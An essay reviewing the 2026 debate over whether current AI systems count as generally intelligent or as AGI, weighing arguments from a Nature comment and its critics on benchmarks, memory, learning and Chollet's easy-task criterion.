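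In their *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, human-like workings or superhuman ability.

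Chen and colleagues propose judging machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, by what they do. Johnson, summarising the argument for the University of California, lists three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argued that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that nobody should demand the third because almost no people would meet it.

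The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing. Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that people most often use "AGI" for a system more generally capable than skilled humans at most mental tasks. One can therefore agree that today's models have a kind of general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI. Todd takes this position because models are better than people in some ways and worse in others. He thinks the human level is worth marking because a system that could do almost everything a person can would be less like a tool and more like an addition to the workforce.

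In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks measure this poorly because developers can train for them. They add that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

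Some of their evidence is out of date. They discount models' solutions to Erdős problems because some of those problems were obscure, but later in the year an AI system solved a version of the well-known Navier–Stokes problem that allows an outside force. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which is weak evidence about ability because companies can be slow to adopt a capable technology. The objection about human help is stronger. OpenAI's staff directed the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, and the company's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

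Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can have different causes. In one experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Their different methods therefore led to different behaviour, which a test of only clear cases would have missed. This is a good reason to test models in many more situations, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

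In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes the stronger claim that we don't need to assume intelligence to explain language models' behaviour, because we know how they generate text. In his view, researchers could establish AGI only by finding behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain. But if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof.

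Others accept that AGI has arrived but consider it weak. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the consultancy set out in August 2025, including pursuing goals independently and learning new skills. Forrester accuses critics of raising the standard towards superintelligence. It says that Gary Marcus helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then switched to ten harder requirements from a bet. But Marcus's denial that AGI has arrived does not depend on the bet, because no published score under the earlier definition comes near 100.

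ARC Prize also declines to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, despite the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, all of which real tasks demand. Such a test can show that a system lacks an ability real tasks require, but not that it has every such ability.

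### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects measuring generality against people. It argues that evolution equipped humans for a narrow set of tasks and that we feel general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. On this view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are bad at it, though he is also bad at it compared with an engine.

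Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Carlsen's losses to engines do show that people are far from the best possible chess players, but not that people can do only a few kinds of thing. He could also learn to drive, cook or speak another language, while a chess engine could do none of these. The paper also appeals to a 1997 theorem that no method of learning or searching does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern at all. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything,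 but not a machine that can do everything people do.

The paper is more persuasive about what developers should aim for. A system could transform medicine while lacking many ordinary human abilities, and some valuable tasks are beyond any person. The paper proposes aiming for systems that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything important. But someone would still have to decide what is important, so this goal has much the same problem as a list of mental abilities.

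### Must one system do everything?

Chen and colleagues are right that no person can do everything people can do. Marie Curie was not an expert in number theory, but nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. A definition that requires a machine to match the best specialist in every field therefore demands more than human-level intelligence.

A weaker requirement, that a system be able to do what most adults can, is harder to dismiss because it would not exclude most people. Most adults can read a clock, tidy an unfamiliar kitchen and remember next month what they learned today. Leading AI systems have failed at these tasks or still do them unreliably, although a definition that covers only mental abilities would leave out tidying the kitchen.

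People share an ability to learn new skills through study and practice more than they share any set of skills. Marie Curie, for example, could have learned number theory if she had wanted to. A current model already knows more number theory than she did, but it cannot yet learn a profession over several years on the job. People who define AGI by what a system can do now will judge the model to be closer to it than people who define AGI by what a system can learn.

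### Which abilities can be missing?

Storing memories was the clearest gap in GPT-5's profile. Henry Molaison had a similar gap after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form new conscious long-term memories. Two years later, he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100, but because of his memory loss he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that such a gap in a machine is a weak reason to deny that it is intelligent, but a strong reason to doubt that it could replace an employee.

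It also matters whether a system can compensate for a missing ability, as Keller did by reading by touch and a model can by keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is. Clark and Chalmers's argument, however, implies that notes a system reliably consults could be part of its memory, as Otto's notebook was part of his. Whether or not the notes count as memory, one can test whether a system using them does as well after a month on a project as a person would.

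### Easy failures and hard successes

François Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this rule, a system that still struggles with one kind of easy task is not AGI, however many difficult theorems it can prove.

The rule draws on a sound habit of judging people. If a student handed in a brilliant proof but could not add fractions, a teacher would suspect copying, because the two skills usually go together in people. Such skills often don't go together in AI systems, so a model's failure to read a clock is little evidence against a proof it wrote, especially if a computer has checked the proof. Nor does the proof give much reason to think the model can read a clock or do anything else we would expect of a good mathematician.

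In Chollet's rule, "easy" means easy for humans. A reversed rule, based on tasks that are easy for machines, would count against people, since hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally and any pocket calculator can. Chollet's rule therefore suits a test of whether machines can replace people, but not a test of intelligence in general.

Lewis uses two examples to show that the value of a success rate depends heavily on the task. An autopilot is useful only if its errors are extremely rare, so improving from 99% to 99.99% may matter more than all the progress before it. In scientific research, even a low rate of breakthroughs could be transformative. A system that solves one important problem in ten is valuable to a mathematician if a proof checker can discard the other nine attempts.
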